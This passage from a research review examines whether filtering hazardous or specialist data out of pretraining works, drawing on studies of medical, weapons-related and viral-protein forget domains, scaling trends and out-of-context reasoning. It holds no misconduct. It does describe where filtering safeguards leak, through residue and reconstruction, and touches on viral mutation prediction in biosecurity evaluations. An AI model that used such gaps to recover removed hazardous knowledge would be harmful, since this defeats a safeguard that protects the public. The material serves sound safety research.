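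### Anthropic's paired experiment

Chen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, published a similar comparison in the same month. They tried to remove a wider range of knowledge, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch and tested them on WMDP questions, but they describe the models' size only as "medium" and give no parameter count. Their filtered model kept about two thirds of its unfiltered twin's above-chance score. On the full biology test, including the questions that are easy to guess, O'Brien and colleagues' models kept 58% under the weak filter and 54% under the strong one.

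In both studies, more than half of the above-chance score on ordinary multiple-choice questions survived filtering. Chen and colleagues report no cloze test, so we can't tell how much of the two thirds that survived in their study is knowledge. Their unfiltered model was also weak, scoring 33.7%, when always choosing the longest answer would earn 46% on the biology questions. Filtering lowered the score by only 2.9 points, perhaps partly because the model had so little hazardous knowledge to begin with.

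At their chosen threshold, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in harmless skills, which they tested with general exam questions, chemistry and biology questions, prose, computer code and mathematics. The mathematics results, however, fluctuated between thresholds. Stricter filtering hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology most. A developer would have to remove material from those same subjects to stop a model from inferring the filtered-out information.

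Chen and colleagues' work on classifiers also casts doubt on any estimate of how much a filter misses that is based on tidy test documents. They compared several classifiers on documents written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, did best with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines missed documents and false alarms into one number, and 1 is perfect.) A much smaller model trained for the task scored 0.94. But when they combined the two to filter real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data, and the small classifier worked better alone than in the combination. They think that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones, and the same could be true of the labelled papers on which O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list caught 98%.

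### One model size

Neither study can show whether filtering becomes less effective as models grow. O'Brien and colleagues trained every filtered biology model at 6.9 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues report results for a single unspecified size. Even if the two sizes were known to differ, comparing the studies wouldn't isolate the effect of model size, because they use different forget domains, filters and training data. O'Brien and colleagues list that effect as future work, and Rathi and Radford have since compared filtered models of several sizes.

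Researchers could still use the released models to study a narrower question, how forget-domain scores change as a model trains on more text. The collection described in EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered* contains 18 models, with 101 saved snapshots from the main training stage and 11 from annealing. If a filtered model's cloze score stayed at chance throughout training while its general biology score improved, inference from adjacent data would look unlikely at this size. A late rise would be harder to interpret, because residue also accumulates as training goes on.

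## Language models filtered at several sizes

In early 2026, Rathi and Radford compared filtered and unfiltered models ranging from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, with medicine as the domain to be forgotten. They found that filtering set the larger models back further as measured by compute slowdown, but this measure can grow even while the filtered models keep getting better at medicine.

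### Medicine removed by document or by token

Rathi and Radford trained all the models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, because even the largest did poorly on medical tests after training on more ordinary web text. They counted subjects such as symptoms, treatments, human physiology and immunology as medicine. They left in non-medical biochemistry and genetics, public health, psychology and animal behaviour, so the filtered models still had plenty of text on related subjects.

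The document filter dropped every page that a classifier judged medical, about 18% of the total. Only about half of the tokens on those pages were medical, so the filter also removed a lot of non-medical text. The token classifier found medical tokens on 77% of all pages, so at least 59% of all pages passed the document filter with some medical wording. The token filter was meant to remove these scattered phrases.

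At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering caused a compute slowdown of about 30-fold, and token removal caused one of over 7,000-fold. The filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American licensing exam, both with the choices shown and in a cloze test. Their scores in other subjects barely changed, apart from a slight drop in biology under token filtering. Rathi and Radford also had the models answer common health questions in their own words and used another language model to judge the answers. Token filtering cut correctness by a factor of 10 or 20 (the paper gives both figures).

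The filtered models may have known some medicine despite their near-chance exam scores. Rathi and Radford gave the exams only to their largest models, because even the unfiltered smaller ones did too badly for a comparison to be useful. A model can evidently train on a fair amount of medical text and still fail these exams. The evidence about size comes from the loss, since exam results at only one size can't show a trend.

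### From two loss curves to a slowdown

When developers match the amount of text to the size of the model, the loss on a given kind of text falls roughly as a power of the training compute, C:

unfiltered loss = a × C^(−α)

filtered loss = b × C^(−β)

Suppose a filtered model trained with compute C, and an unfiltered model reaches the same loss with a smaller amount, C′. Then a × C′^(−α) = b × C^(−β), and solving for C′ gives the slowdown

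S = C / C′ = (b/a)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α).

If the two exponents are equal, the slowdown is the same at every size. If the filtered models have the smaller exponent, it grows with compute, and this is what Rathi and Radford found for medicine. It would shrink only if β were larger than α, so that each increase in compute reduced the filtered models' loss by a larger percentage than the unfiltered models'. (They joined their measured points with straight lines on a logarithmic plot instead of fitting one curve, but the logic is the same.)

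For example, suppose a filtered model trained with 10²⁰ arithmetic operations has the same medical loss as an unfiltered one trained with about 1.4 × 10¹⁶. The slowdown is the first number divided by the second, about 7,100. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. If both models were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using compute efficiently, the filtered model would have about 900 million parameters and the unfiltered one about 11 million.

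The table also includes a pair of models trained with a hundredth of the compute. The losses are invented, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.02.

| | 10¹⁸ operations | 10²⁰ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered loss | 3.02 | 2.40 |
| Filtered loss | 4.10 | 3.74 |
| Compute of the matching unfiltered model | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Slowdown | 450 | 7,100 |

The larger filtered model, trained with 100 times more compute, predicts medical text clearly better than the smaller one. But an unfiltered model would need only about six times more compute for the same improvement, so the slowdown from filtering rose 16-fold.

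The slowdown can rise even if filtered and unfiltered models improve by the same amount. If the gap in loss had stayed at 1.08, the larger filtered model would have had a loss of 3.48 and a slowdown of about 1,700, nearly four times that of the smaller model. Each further drop in loss takes more compute than the last, so the same gap corresponds to a larger ratio of compute at larger sizes.

A filtered model's slowdown can keep growing even if the model reconstructs a lot. Much of medicine is a record of observations that can't be fully inferred from the permitted text, so there is an entropy floor below which a model trained only on that text can't reduce its loss on those facts. A filtered model that had worked out everything the permitted text implies would level off at this floor while unfiltered models kept improving. From then on, its slowdown would grow almost in proportion to its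 compute.

### Whether filtered models still improve at medicine

Rathi and Radford's filtered models improve with size. Their largest document-filtered model matches an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute, which would have about 330 million parameters. Their smallest document-filtered model was worse at medicine than an unfiltered model of the same size, 61 million parameters. The larger document-filtered models must therefore have improved a good deal.

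For token removal, the same arithmetic gives an unfiltered equivalent of about 22 million parameters, below the range of 61 million to 1.8 billion that Rathi and Radford report. The figure of 7,000 therefore depends on how the unfiltered curve runs below that range, and is best read as an order of magnitude. The evidence that the models improved is Rathi and Radford's finding that the filtered curves slope less steeply than the unfiltered one, which implies that the filtered curves still slope downwards. The figure of 7,000 can't establish that improvement.

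Some of this improvement could be reconstruction, but there are other likely causes. Better grammar probably explains only a small part of it, because Rathi and Radford stripped the non-medical tokens from their test articles. But an article on a drug repeats the drug's name many times, and a larger model is better at predicting a name it has seen in the opening lines. It takes the name from the text, as it would take an answer supplied in a prompt, rather than reconstructing it. The largest models also trained on about 30 times as much text as the smallest, so they saw about 30 times as much of the medical text that the filter missed.

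Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also filtered medical text out of FineWeb-Edu and trained models of four sizes. They measured the loss on the correct answers to medical questions, which is a more direct measure of knowledge. The table shows how much higher this loss was than for an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token removal |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 2.39 |
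| 224 million | 1.24 | 2.47 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 2.61 |
| 1,030 million | 1.27 | 3.04 |

The gap between the unfiltered and document-filtered models stays flat as model size increases. If the unfiltered models got better at these questions as they grew, the document-filtered ones improved about as much. This doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford, since the slowdown can rise while the gap stays flat, but it is less reassuring about the same filter.

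The gap for token removal widens with model size, reaching 3.04 at the largest. However, Glarou and Jaggi removed 20% of the tokens at that size and 15% at the others, and the extra loss on biology questions also rose there, from 0.72 to 1.01. The stricter filter therefore explains part of the jump. Among the models filtered at 15%, the gap grew only from 2.39 to 2.61, and chance could account for some of that growth because they pretrained each model just once.

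Their experiment also shows that loss on medical articles only loosely tracks medical knowledge. After further training on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a short novel, the largest document-filtered model predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. That is too little text to teach the missing medicine, so the model more likely picked up the style and vocabulary of medical papers, which made up for what it didn't know. Learning style and vocabulary could similarly explain a modest fall in medical loss as filtered models get larger.

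### Residue or inference from biology

The document-filtered models probably learned most of their medicine from scattered phrases that their filter missed, rather than by inferring it from adjacent data. Both filters leave general biology in the training data, and the token filter leaves more of it because it keeps the non-medical half of the pages that the document filter removes. If the document-filtered models had mainly inferred their medicine from such material, the token-filtered models should have been able to infer about as much. Instead, the slowdown was about 30-fold with the document filter and over 7,000-fold with the token filter.

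Part of the difference is an artefact of measuring loss. Training never rewards a token-filtered model for producing a medical word, so the model may give such words very low probabilities even when it has learned something about the subject. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss favours this kind of filter, which is why they also tested the models on exams. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on the licensing questions and on the medical part of MMLU, so the evidence for residue doesn't come from loss alone.

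They also weakened the filter by flipping some of the classifier's labels at random, then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. Even a small increase over the classifier's usual error rate of 11% made filtering much less effective. Random flips let in more medical text but leave most of the biology text in place, which again suggests that the models were learning mainly from medical text that got past the filter.

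In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of data that slips past a filter, in a controlled version of how GPT-2 accidentally learned some French. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the domain to be filtered out. English stories contain almost no information about Spanish vocabulary, so a perfectly filtered model has little to reconstruct it from. When the researchers let a small share of the Spanish stories through, the model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly.

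Shilov and colleagues argue that larger models will need more accurate filters. They rely on research into data poisoning, which found that the number of harmful documents someone must plant in the training data to change a model's behaviour stays roughly constant as models grow. If text that a filter misses works the same way, a filter with a fixed error rate becomes less adequate as the training text grows, because it misses more documents in total. But planted documents, unlike stray medical phrases, are written to have an effect. Rathi and Radford's slowdown also grew with model size even though their classifier's error rate stayed the same.

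Shilov and colleagues also tested the effect of adjacent data directly, though at only one size, 254 million parameters. They trained models on Wikipedia, with biology as the forget domain. Removing the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment along with those on biology raised the loss on biology more than removing the biology articles alone. So the models had learned some biology from the neighbouring subjects, as the argument for reconstruction requires. But they may have read it there rather than inferring it, since an article filed under medicine often contains a paragraph of biology.

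### Medical words left in view

Rathi and Radford built two versions of the token filter. In the removal version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never saw it. In the masking version, they left the token in the text but did not train the model to predict it. The model could still use the token as context for the permitted words that followed.

If the classifier flags only the drug's name in "She took an ibuprofen and could soon walk without wincing", a model trained with masking never learns to write "ibuprofen", but it predicts the rest of the sentence better if it knows what ibuprofen does. Training therefore still shapes how the model represents the word. Because the removed text influences the weights, the entropy floor for permitted text doesn't apply to a masked model.

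Removal was more thorough than masking. When Rathi and Radford trained their largest models further on medical text, the removal model needed about four times as much of it as the masked model to catch up with the unfiltered model. The masked model had apparently learned something useful about medical words from the text around them. This is a modest form of out-of-context learning, but it depends on text that an ordinary document filter would delete.

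The models' written answers suggest how inference from permitted text can fail. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the removal model described a cold as "a lack of heat", usually below 10 °C. The masked model also talked about temperatures below freezing, but mentioned that Covid is a virus. Both seem to have substituted the everyday meaning of "cold" for the medical one. These are single answers from weak models, but a larger model that relied on the most common permitted meaning would make the same mistake in more fluent prose.

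Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of their smallest models, which had 61 million parameters. The classifiers could tell medical from non-medical text about as well in filtered models as in the unfiltered one. But with token filtering, they were much worse at telling papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease. This suggests that the token-filtered models had learned to separate medicine from other subjects without learning how medicine is organised. Repeating the test on larger models would be useful, since reconstruction should gradually restore distinctions between medical fields.

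### Four specialist subjects at up to 5 billion parameters

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They mainly studied a training method that stores each sensitive subject in a detachable part of the model, but they also trained ordinary filtered models for comparison. The sensitive subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a programming language rare enough to stand in for a company's private code. Each made up about 0.25% of the training text.

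They report a compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training that the unfiltered twin had completed when it reached the filtered model's loss. A ratio of 0.5 means the filtered model has the same loss as its twin had halfway through training. The ratio is the inverse of a slowdown, but it is measured within a single training run. Rathi and Radford compared separate models of different sizes, so figures from the two studies aren't comparable.

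As the models grew, the ratio for the removed subjects fell, while performance on the rest of the data stayed about the same. It isn't clear that the ratio fell for every subject. For the comparison across sizes, Roland and colleagues kept virology in the training data and removed the other three subjects, and the trend they plot is an average over those three. That average could fall even if the ratio for one subject did not change. The comparison also did not test the effect of removing virology.

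Separate curves would be especially useful because the subjects differ in how much can be inferred about them from the permitted text. A model trained on a dozen other programming languages has learned about loops, functions and recursion, so it could plausibly work out a good deal of Lisp. It has much less information from which to work out the measured properties of atomic nuclei. If larger models reconstruct what they can, the gap should widen less for Lisp than for nuclear physics.

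Their filter was also loose. Roland and colleagues labelled text by its source, so an educational web page about computer security counted as general text and stayed in. The filtered models were trained without the specialist papers and the Lisp code, but probably still saw a lot of introductory material on the same subjects. The larger filtered models didn't make up for the missing papers with that material, at least not enough to keep pace with the unfiltered models.

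It was hard for the filtered models to keep up, however, because the larger unfiltered models trained on more specialist text, from about 2.4 million tokens of each subject for the smallest model to about 250 million for the largest. Roland and colleagues speculate that small models mostly learn general features of language, which a filtered model can learn just as well from other text, and that only larger models also learn specialist content. This fits the protein models, where the gap also widened because the unfiltered models improved faster. If they are right, the gap widens because larger unfiltered models learn more from the specialist text, and filtered models may still be inferring a little more at each size.

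The results for the largest models are also less certain, because Roland and colleagues trained three copies of each model below 2 billion parameters but only one each at 2 billion and 5 billion.

### Extending the trend to frontier models

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, a possibility they call "U-shaped" scaling. If such models learned dangerous skills from the few samples that a filter misses, the loss of filtered models would begin to fall faster than that of unfiltered models as model size grew. Learning from examples in the prompt might not appear in a closed-book loss curve.

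Rathi and Radford report no such bend in the range they tested. But their models were too small to be good at learning from a handful of examples, so the smooth curve is poor evidence about models that are good at it. They also didn't test whether long written reasoning would help. They call for studies beyond 7 billion parameters. They expect filtering to remain useful even after a reversal, because a model that has to work out a removed subject in writing gives monitoring software more to detect.

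Even a model with 7 billion parameters would be much smaller than frontier models. Companies rarely publish the sizes of their leading models, but Meta did for Llama 3.1 in 2024, which makes it a useful though dated comparison. The compute figures below assume six operations per parameter per token.

| Largest model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | about 36 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ |
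| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | about 100 billion | 3 × 10²¹ |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | about 15 trillion | 4 × 10²⁵ |

Rathi and Radford's models span a factor of about 900 in compute. Their trend would have to continue over a further factor of about 90,000 to reach Llama 3.1. Roland and colleagues trained a model that comes closer, but Llama 3.1 still used about 12,000 times as much compute, and they say they haven't verified whether the trend holds at frontier scale.

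O'Brien and colleagues trained their biology models with more than 50 times as much compute as Rathi and Radford's largest model, and the filtered ones still scored at about chance on the cloze test. Because the subject and filter were different and the models were all one size, these results can't be used to extend the curve, but they show no sign that a reversal had begun by that amount of compute.

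## Protein and genome models trained without viruses

Proteins are easier to compare than web pages. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters that stand for its amino acids. Proteins with a common ancestor usually have similar strings, so a program can align two of them and count the matching letters. Nobody has a good measure of how close a permitted web page is to a removed one, which makes it hard to say what a filtered text model could have inferred. With proteins, a researcher can remove a forget domain from the training data, then remove every permitted protein above a chosen similarity to it, and measure how much worse the model gets. Maiwald and colleagues did this with viral proteins.

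### Hidden letters and mutated proteins

A protein language model predicts missing letters in these strings. Maiwald and colleagues used the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of openly released protein models. During training, the model sees a protein with some letters hidden and uses the letters on both sides to assign a probability to each possible letter at the hidden positions. Loss works as it does for text, except that the researchers hide each letter of a test protein in turn. A model that gave all 20 letters the same probability would have a loss of ln 20, or about 3.0. The largest unfiltered model had a loss of 1.05, equivalent to a typical probability of 35% for the right letter, on retroviruses, the viral family it predicted best.

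A second test concerns mutations. Laboratories make many variants of a protein, often with a single letter changed, and measure how well each variant works. The model's score for a change is

score = ln p(new letter) − ln p(original letter),

with that position hidden. If the model gives the original letter a probability of 60% and the new one 1%, the score is −4.1, which counts as a prediction that the change does harm. The researchers rank all the variants by this score and compare the order with the laboratory's. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

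The test is closed-book, because the model gets no laboratory results, and there are no answer choices to exploit. But a model can score above 0 on viral proteins without any viral training data, because some changes damage almost any protein.

### Four nested filters

Maiwald and colleagues started from about 50 million proteins in UniRef50, a public collection that groups similar sequences and keeps one representative of each group. They built four filters, and each broader filter also removes everything the narrower ones do.

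| Filter | What it removes | Proteins removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human viruses | Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Eukaryote viruses | Virus families that infect organisms whose cells have a nucleus | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | Every viral protein | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Viruses and relatives | Every viral protein and its non-viral relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

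A non-viral protein counts as a relative if at least 30% of its letters match those of a viral protein when the two are aligned over most of their length. These relatives are adjacent data, like the neighbours of gallium in the periodic table, and they outnumber the viral proteins by more than four to one. The researchers removed from the training data any protein at least 80% identical to a test protein, so that even the unfiltered models couldn't succeed by memorising a near copy.

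The models had 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, and each trained on about 315 billion tokens. The larger models therefore didn't train on more data than the smaller ones, unlike in the text experiments that compared several sizes.

### A wider gap and a better filtered model

The table shows how much filtering raised the loss on 5,161 viral test proteins and how it changed the rank correlation in 31 sets of measurements on mutated viral proteins. "Removed" means removed from the training data.

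| Parameters | Added loss, all viruses removed | Further loss, relatives removed too | Change in rank correlation, all viruses removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.0005 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.0007 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.012 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.036 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.086 | −0.124 |

The filtering gap in loss grew with each increase in model size, as it did in some of the text models. At 3 billion parameters, removing viruses from the training data lowered the typical probability of the correct letter by about 16%. At every size, the filtered models' loss on non-viral proteins stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered models'. Below 650 million parameters, the changes in rank correlation are too small to distinguish from chance.

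From the smallest size to the largest, the rank correlation on viral mutations improved by 0.071 for the model trained without viruses and by 0.196 for the unfiltered model. The filtered model's gain was 36% of the unfiltered model's, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 60%. On non-viral mutations, its gain was 99% of the unfiltered model's.

The filtered model's score as a share of the unfiltered model's must have fallen with size, because the smallest filtered and unfiltered models scored almost the same. With the widest filter, the share at 3 billion parameters was about 55% on 18 of the viral measurement sets (0.141 against 0.257). By both the gap and the share, filtering worked better on larger models. But the largest filtered model still made better predictions about viruses than the smaller filtered models.

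General knowledge of proteins probably explains part of the 0.071. Some of the laboratory measurements record whether a variant still folds into a stable shape, and others record whether it still functions. In the two largest models, filtering hurt predictions of function more than predictions of stability. Folding obeys the same physics in viruses and in cells, so a model can learn about it from permitted proteins, whereas what a virus needs from a protein depends on the virus. The comparison is rough because only six of the viral sets measured stability, and they covered different proteins from the rest.

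In a third test, the researchers checked whether a simple predictor, fitted to the model's internal activity on 20 non-viral proteins, could tell which distant parts of a viral protein touch each other when it folds. Removing viruses from the training data lowered the predictor's precision by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters and 2.8 points at 3 billion. These small losses again suggest that cellular proteins provide much of the information a model needs about protein shape.

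### What the relatives add

Comparing the two widest filters shows how much the filtered models gained from adjacent data. In the two smallest models, removing the relatives as well as the viruses made no measurable difference. In the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, it raised the loss on viral proteins by a further 0.086. Removing both raised that model's loss by about 0.259 in total, so keeping the relatives offset 33% of the increase. The same calculation gives 22% at 650 million parameters and 14% at 150 million.

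This supports the premise that larger models draw more from permitted material. Every model trained on the same relatives for the same number of steps, so the larger ones didn't benefit just from seeing more of them. Longer training also helped. On a separate set of viral proteins, the 650-million-parameter model's benefit rose from 0.020 at an early snapshot to 0.040 at the end of training.

The remaining gap still widened, because larger unfiltered models also learned more from the viral proteins themselves. Between the two largest sizes, the benefit from relatives and the remaining gap each grew by about 0.05. If the benefit kept accelerating, the gap could eventually stop widening, but that is only a guess based on five model sizes with one training run each.

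Some of the benefit may also come from viral genes that remain in the data after filtering, because viruses leave copies of their genes in their hosts' genomes and a database may list those copies under the host. This matters particularly for phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. At 650 million parameters, removing all viral proteins raised the loss on a test group of phages and unclassified viruses by only 0.029. Also removing the relatives of those proteins left the loss on this group 0.068 higher than under the human-virus filter, which had kept the phages in the training data. The bacterial relatives of phage proteins therefore seem to have helped the model more than the proteins labelled as phage. If many of those relatives are old phage genes, the model learned about phages from phage sequences that were labelled as bacterial.

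A cut-off of 30% covers both these misfiled genes and distant relatives with a different function. Measuring the benefit separately for close and distant relatives would show how much of it requires inference. Until then, 33% is better read as an upper estimate of what the largest model reconstructed from relatives.

O'Brien and colleagues found no clear benefit from extra adjacent documents in a text model with 6.9 billion parameters. One possible reason for the difference is that a related protein shares many letters with the missing one, which makes it a direct clue. A general biology article may have no such relation to the specialist papers that a filter removed.

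### Damage by viral family

The narrower filters left some viruses in the training data, so performance on removed and remaining families can be compared. At 650 million parameters, each filter mainly reduced performance on the families it removed. Performance on the remaining families changed little, and most of the apparent exceptions had few test proteins. The models learned each family largely from its own members, and the other families were a poor substitute.

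The adjacent data, meaning other viruses and non-viral relatives, still helped somewhat. The narrowest and widest filters both exclude one group of human-infecting viruses, and they differ only in that the widest also removes the adjacent data. The loss on that group was 0.098 higher under the widest filter. Removing all viruses but none of their non-viral relatives had raised the loss on the same group by 0.361 over the unfiltered model.

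The averages in the table also depend heavily on retroviruses. When Maiwald and colleagues removed all viruses from the largest model's training data, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the total increase in loss among families with at least 20 test proteins. Retroviruses make up only 3% of the viral proteins that the filter removed. They make up 18% of the test set because the researchers sampled test proteins by group, which partly explains their large effect on the averages.

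Mutation scores show the same imbalance. Six of the 31 measurement sets come from retroviruses, and they account for just over half of the overall drop in rank correlation. The correlation fell by an average of 0.342 on those six sets and about 0.07 on the other 25. Retroviruses are the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any fall. There is therefore good evidence that filtering weakens a model's predictions about mutations in retroviruses, but little evidence for most other families.

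Filtering may have reduced performance most on retroviruses because the unfiltered model had learned most about them. Across virus families, the two larger filtered models tended to lose more where their unfiltered counterparts had done better. A small gap is therefore not necessarily a sign of reconstruction, because the unfiltered model may have learned little in the first place. The gap for influenza A was only 0.008 at 650 million parameters, but the researchers had removed close matches to a large set of influenza proteins from the training data before applying any filter, so the unfiltered model also had less to learn from.

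Protein models are generally weak on viruses. *Intrinsic dataset features drive mutational effect prediction by protein language models* compares predictions from the ordinary 650-million-parameter ESM-2 model, which had no viral filter, for 41 sets of mutations in viral proteins and 33 in cellular ones. The predictions were systematically worse for the viral proteins. If unfiltered models were better at viruses, the gap between them and filtered models might be wider.

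### Practice on permitted mutations

Maiwald and colleagues also tested whether further training on permitted data could improve a filtered model's predictions for viral proteins. They further trained the 3-billion-parameter model that had been built without viruses or their relatives, using 122 sets of laboratory results for mutations in non-viral proteins. Its average rank correlation on 18 viral sets rose from 0.141 to 0.214. The unfiltered model scored 0.257 without this further training, so the filtered model closed 63% of the gap.

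However, the unfiltered model also improved after the same training on non-viral results, to about 0.305. The gap between the two models therefore shrank from 0.116 to 0.091, or by 22%. Both models seem mostly to have learned how to rank mutations, which helps with any protein. The filtered model became more useful for viruses but did not recover most of what the unfiltered model had learned from viral data.

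The researchers repeated the test on 16 other viral sets unrelated to the viral proteins in their main experiment. Practice on non-viral mutations closed 33% of the original gap there. When the unfiltered twin received the same practice, the gap narrowed by only 20%, from 0.154 to 0.123. Training a filtered model on the removed viral proteins themselves restored nearly all of the lost performance. This took little training, although larger models needed more.

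### Evo 2 and ESM3-open

Developers have also filtered viruses out of the training data for much larger biological models. Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners, is trained to predict each letter of a DNA sequence from the letters before it. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes versions with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters. The developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, but kept phages, which infect bacteria. The model predicted the excluded viruses' genomes poorly. The probabilities it gave to mutated proteins from human viruses did not correlate with how well those proteins worked.

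Arc Institute repeated these findings when the work appeared in *Nature* in 2026. It also reported that when its researchers tried to make *Evo 2* generate proteins of disease-causing viruses, the results were "effectively random". So the model, which has billions of parameters and was trained on trillions of DNA letters from bacteria, phages, plants and animals, had apparently reconstructed very little about the viruses left out of its training data.

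Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, independently tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on 16 sets of mutations in human viruses. Its rank correlations averaged 0.034 in absolute value, which is close to zero. But they report that a simple predictor fitted to the model's internal activity did about as well as a model trained without a viral filter. This could mean that Evo 2 had inferred something about viruses that its ordinary output doesn't reveal. However, the predictor had learned from measured viral mutations, so some of its success must come from those examples.

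*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same version of Evo 2 had a median perplexity of 3.83 on 12 human-infecting viruses. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and a model that gave the four DNA letters equal probability would score 4, so Evo 2 did barely better than that. However, Black and colleagues had shortened the stretch of DNA the model could read at once, which may have worsened its score.

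They then further trained one copy of the model on phages and another on human-infecting viruses, and tested both on viruses that neither had seen. The phage copy's perplexity was 3.73 and the human-virus copy's was 3.55, a difference that could be due to chance. On a test of predicting which mutations have a particular effect in an unseen virus, the phage copy did no better than guessing. The human-virus copy scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a specialised tool scored 0.8. Phage data was of little use here, and even data from closely related viruses helped only a little.

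Wei and colleagues similarly found that evolutionary distance matters. After further training on some viruses, Evo 2 quickly got better at predicting a held-out species from the same genus, a group of closely related species. For a held-out genus in the same wider family, it improved by about 20% in one case and did not measurably improve in the other.

Evo 2 has no otherwise identical version trained on unfiltered data, so none of these studies can show how much of its weakness comes from the filter. Maiwald and colleagues make this point about the work of Black and colleagues. The released model's low score also does not show whether it learned more about viruses than a smaller filtered model would have.

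ESM3-open is a protein model whose developers removed viral proteins from its training data, along with proteins from an official list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers found that filtering made predictions about viral mutations substantially worse but barely affected performance on other proteins. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that viral proteins still occupy a separate region of the model's internal activity from cellular ones, as they do in related models trained on a few viral proteins. This separation doesn't require much information about viruses, because a model can detect that a protein is unlike those in its training data. Rathi and Radford's filtered text models similarly distinguished medical from other text despite having little medical knowledge.

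### From proteins to text

Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so their statistical tests account for variation between test proteins but not between training runs. A steady rise across five model sizes is unlikely to be pure luck, but the exact amount of each increase could be. They also trained for 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2 models. In the models with 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the gap was still growing when training stopped, so longer training would probably have widened it.

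Their tests are indirect measures of the abilities that worry developers. A model that predicts hidden letters better isn't necessarily better at helping someone cause harm, and there is no accepted way to calculate one from the other. The tests also didn't include retrieval. Some protein models retrieve related sequences before making a prediction, much as a text model uses a search tool, and Maiwald and colleagues expect this could make filtering less effective.

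Applying the results to text requires even more caution. Reconstruction could be easier in text, because a permitted web page can state a general rule, summarise a removed paper or describe the same fact in different words, whereas a protein database contains sequences but no explanations. Text models can also write out intermediate steps, which these protein models can't. But reconstruction could also be harder in text. Related proteins share ancestry and obey the same physics, so a filtered model has real patterns to extend, while the arbitrary facts in a removed document have no such links to the permitted text.

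## Experiments that hide a fact and leave hints

Researchers can avoid the problem of residue by inventing a fact that no existing document states, so the model can't have read it in a page that a filter missed. They write a small set of documents that each contain a small clue to the fact, fine-tune a model on them (a short extra round of training after pretraining), and then ask it for the fact. These experiments provide the clearest evidence that language models can do out-of-context reasoning, but under conditions much more favourable than those in a filtered training set.

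### The unnamed city

*Connecting the Dots* describes the best-known experiment of this kind. Treutlein and colleagues gave five famous cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) code names such as "City 50337" and wrote 5,045 short training documents about each. Nearly all of these gave the distance or compass direction between the code-named city and one of 500 real cities. For example, one gave the distance from City 50337 to Santiago as 11,800 kilometres. These 500 cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the code-named city, so the model couldn't guess from a close neighbour. The researchers also changed each distance by a random amount of up to 200 kilometres, so that the figures wouldn't match any the model had memorised.

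A single distance only places the city somewhere on a circle, such as the one formed by all points 11,800 kilometres from Santiago. A second distance narrows the location to the two points where the circles cross, and a third usually rules one out. With 500 distances, the random errors largely cancel out, and a surveyor could place the city to within about 10 kilometres. The documents together therefore determine the city's location, though none of them states it.

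Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on all 25,225 documents. They then asked each copy which city a code name stood for, with no clues in the prompt and no written reasoning. The copies named the right city 56% of the time. A model that had identified the five cities but couldn't match them to their code names would score 20%. The researchers also asked which of five dishes people eat in City 50337. The wrong choices came from neighbouring countries. On average, the copies gave the right dish a probability of 57%.

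GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 of the clues in its prompt than the copies did after training on the clues, so the copies had probably made the inference during training.

However, the results depended heavily on how famous the city was. When the hidden city was Ankara, fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the clues included distances to nearby Turkish cities. They could distinguish Paris from London but had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French city. The clues were sufficient to identify the city in these cases too, but the model's bias toward famous cities outweighed them. This is evidence against easy reconstruction of a forget domain, because the specialist facts that a developer removes are usually obscure, like the small French city.

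### Coins, functions and parities

Treutlein and colleagues also tried four more abstract tasks. The table shows GPT-3.5's score on each, next to the score a model could reach without inferring the hidden fact.

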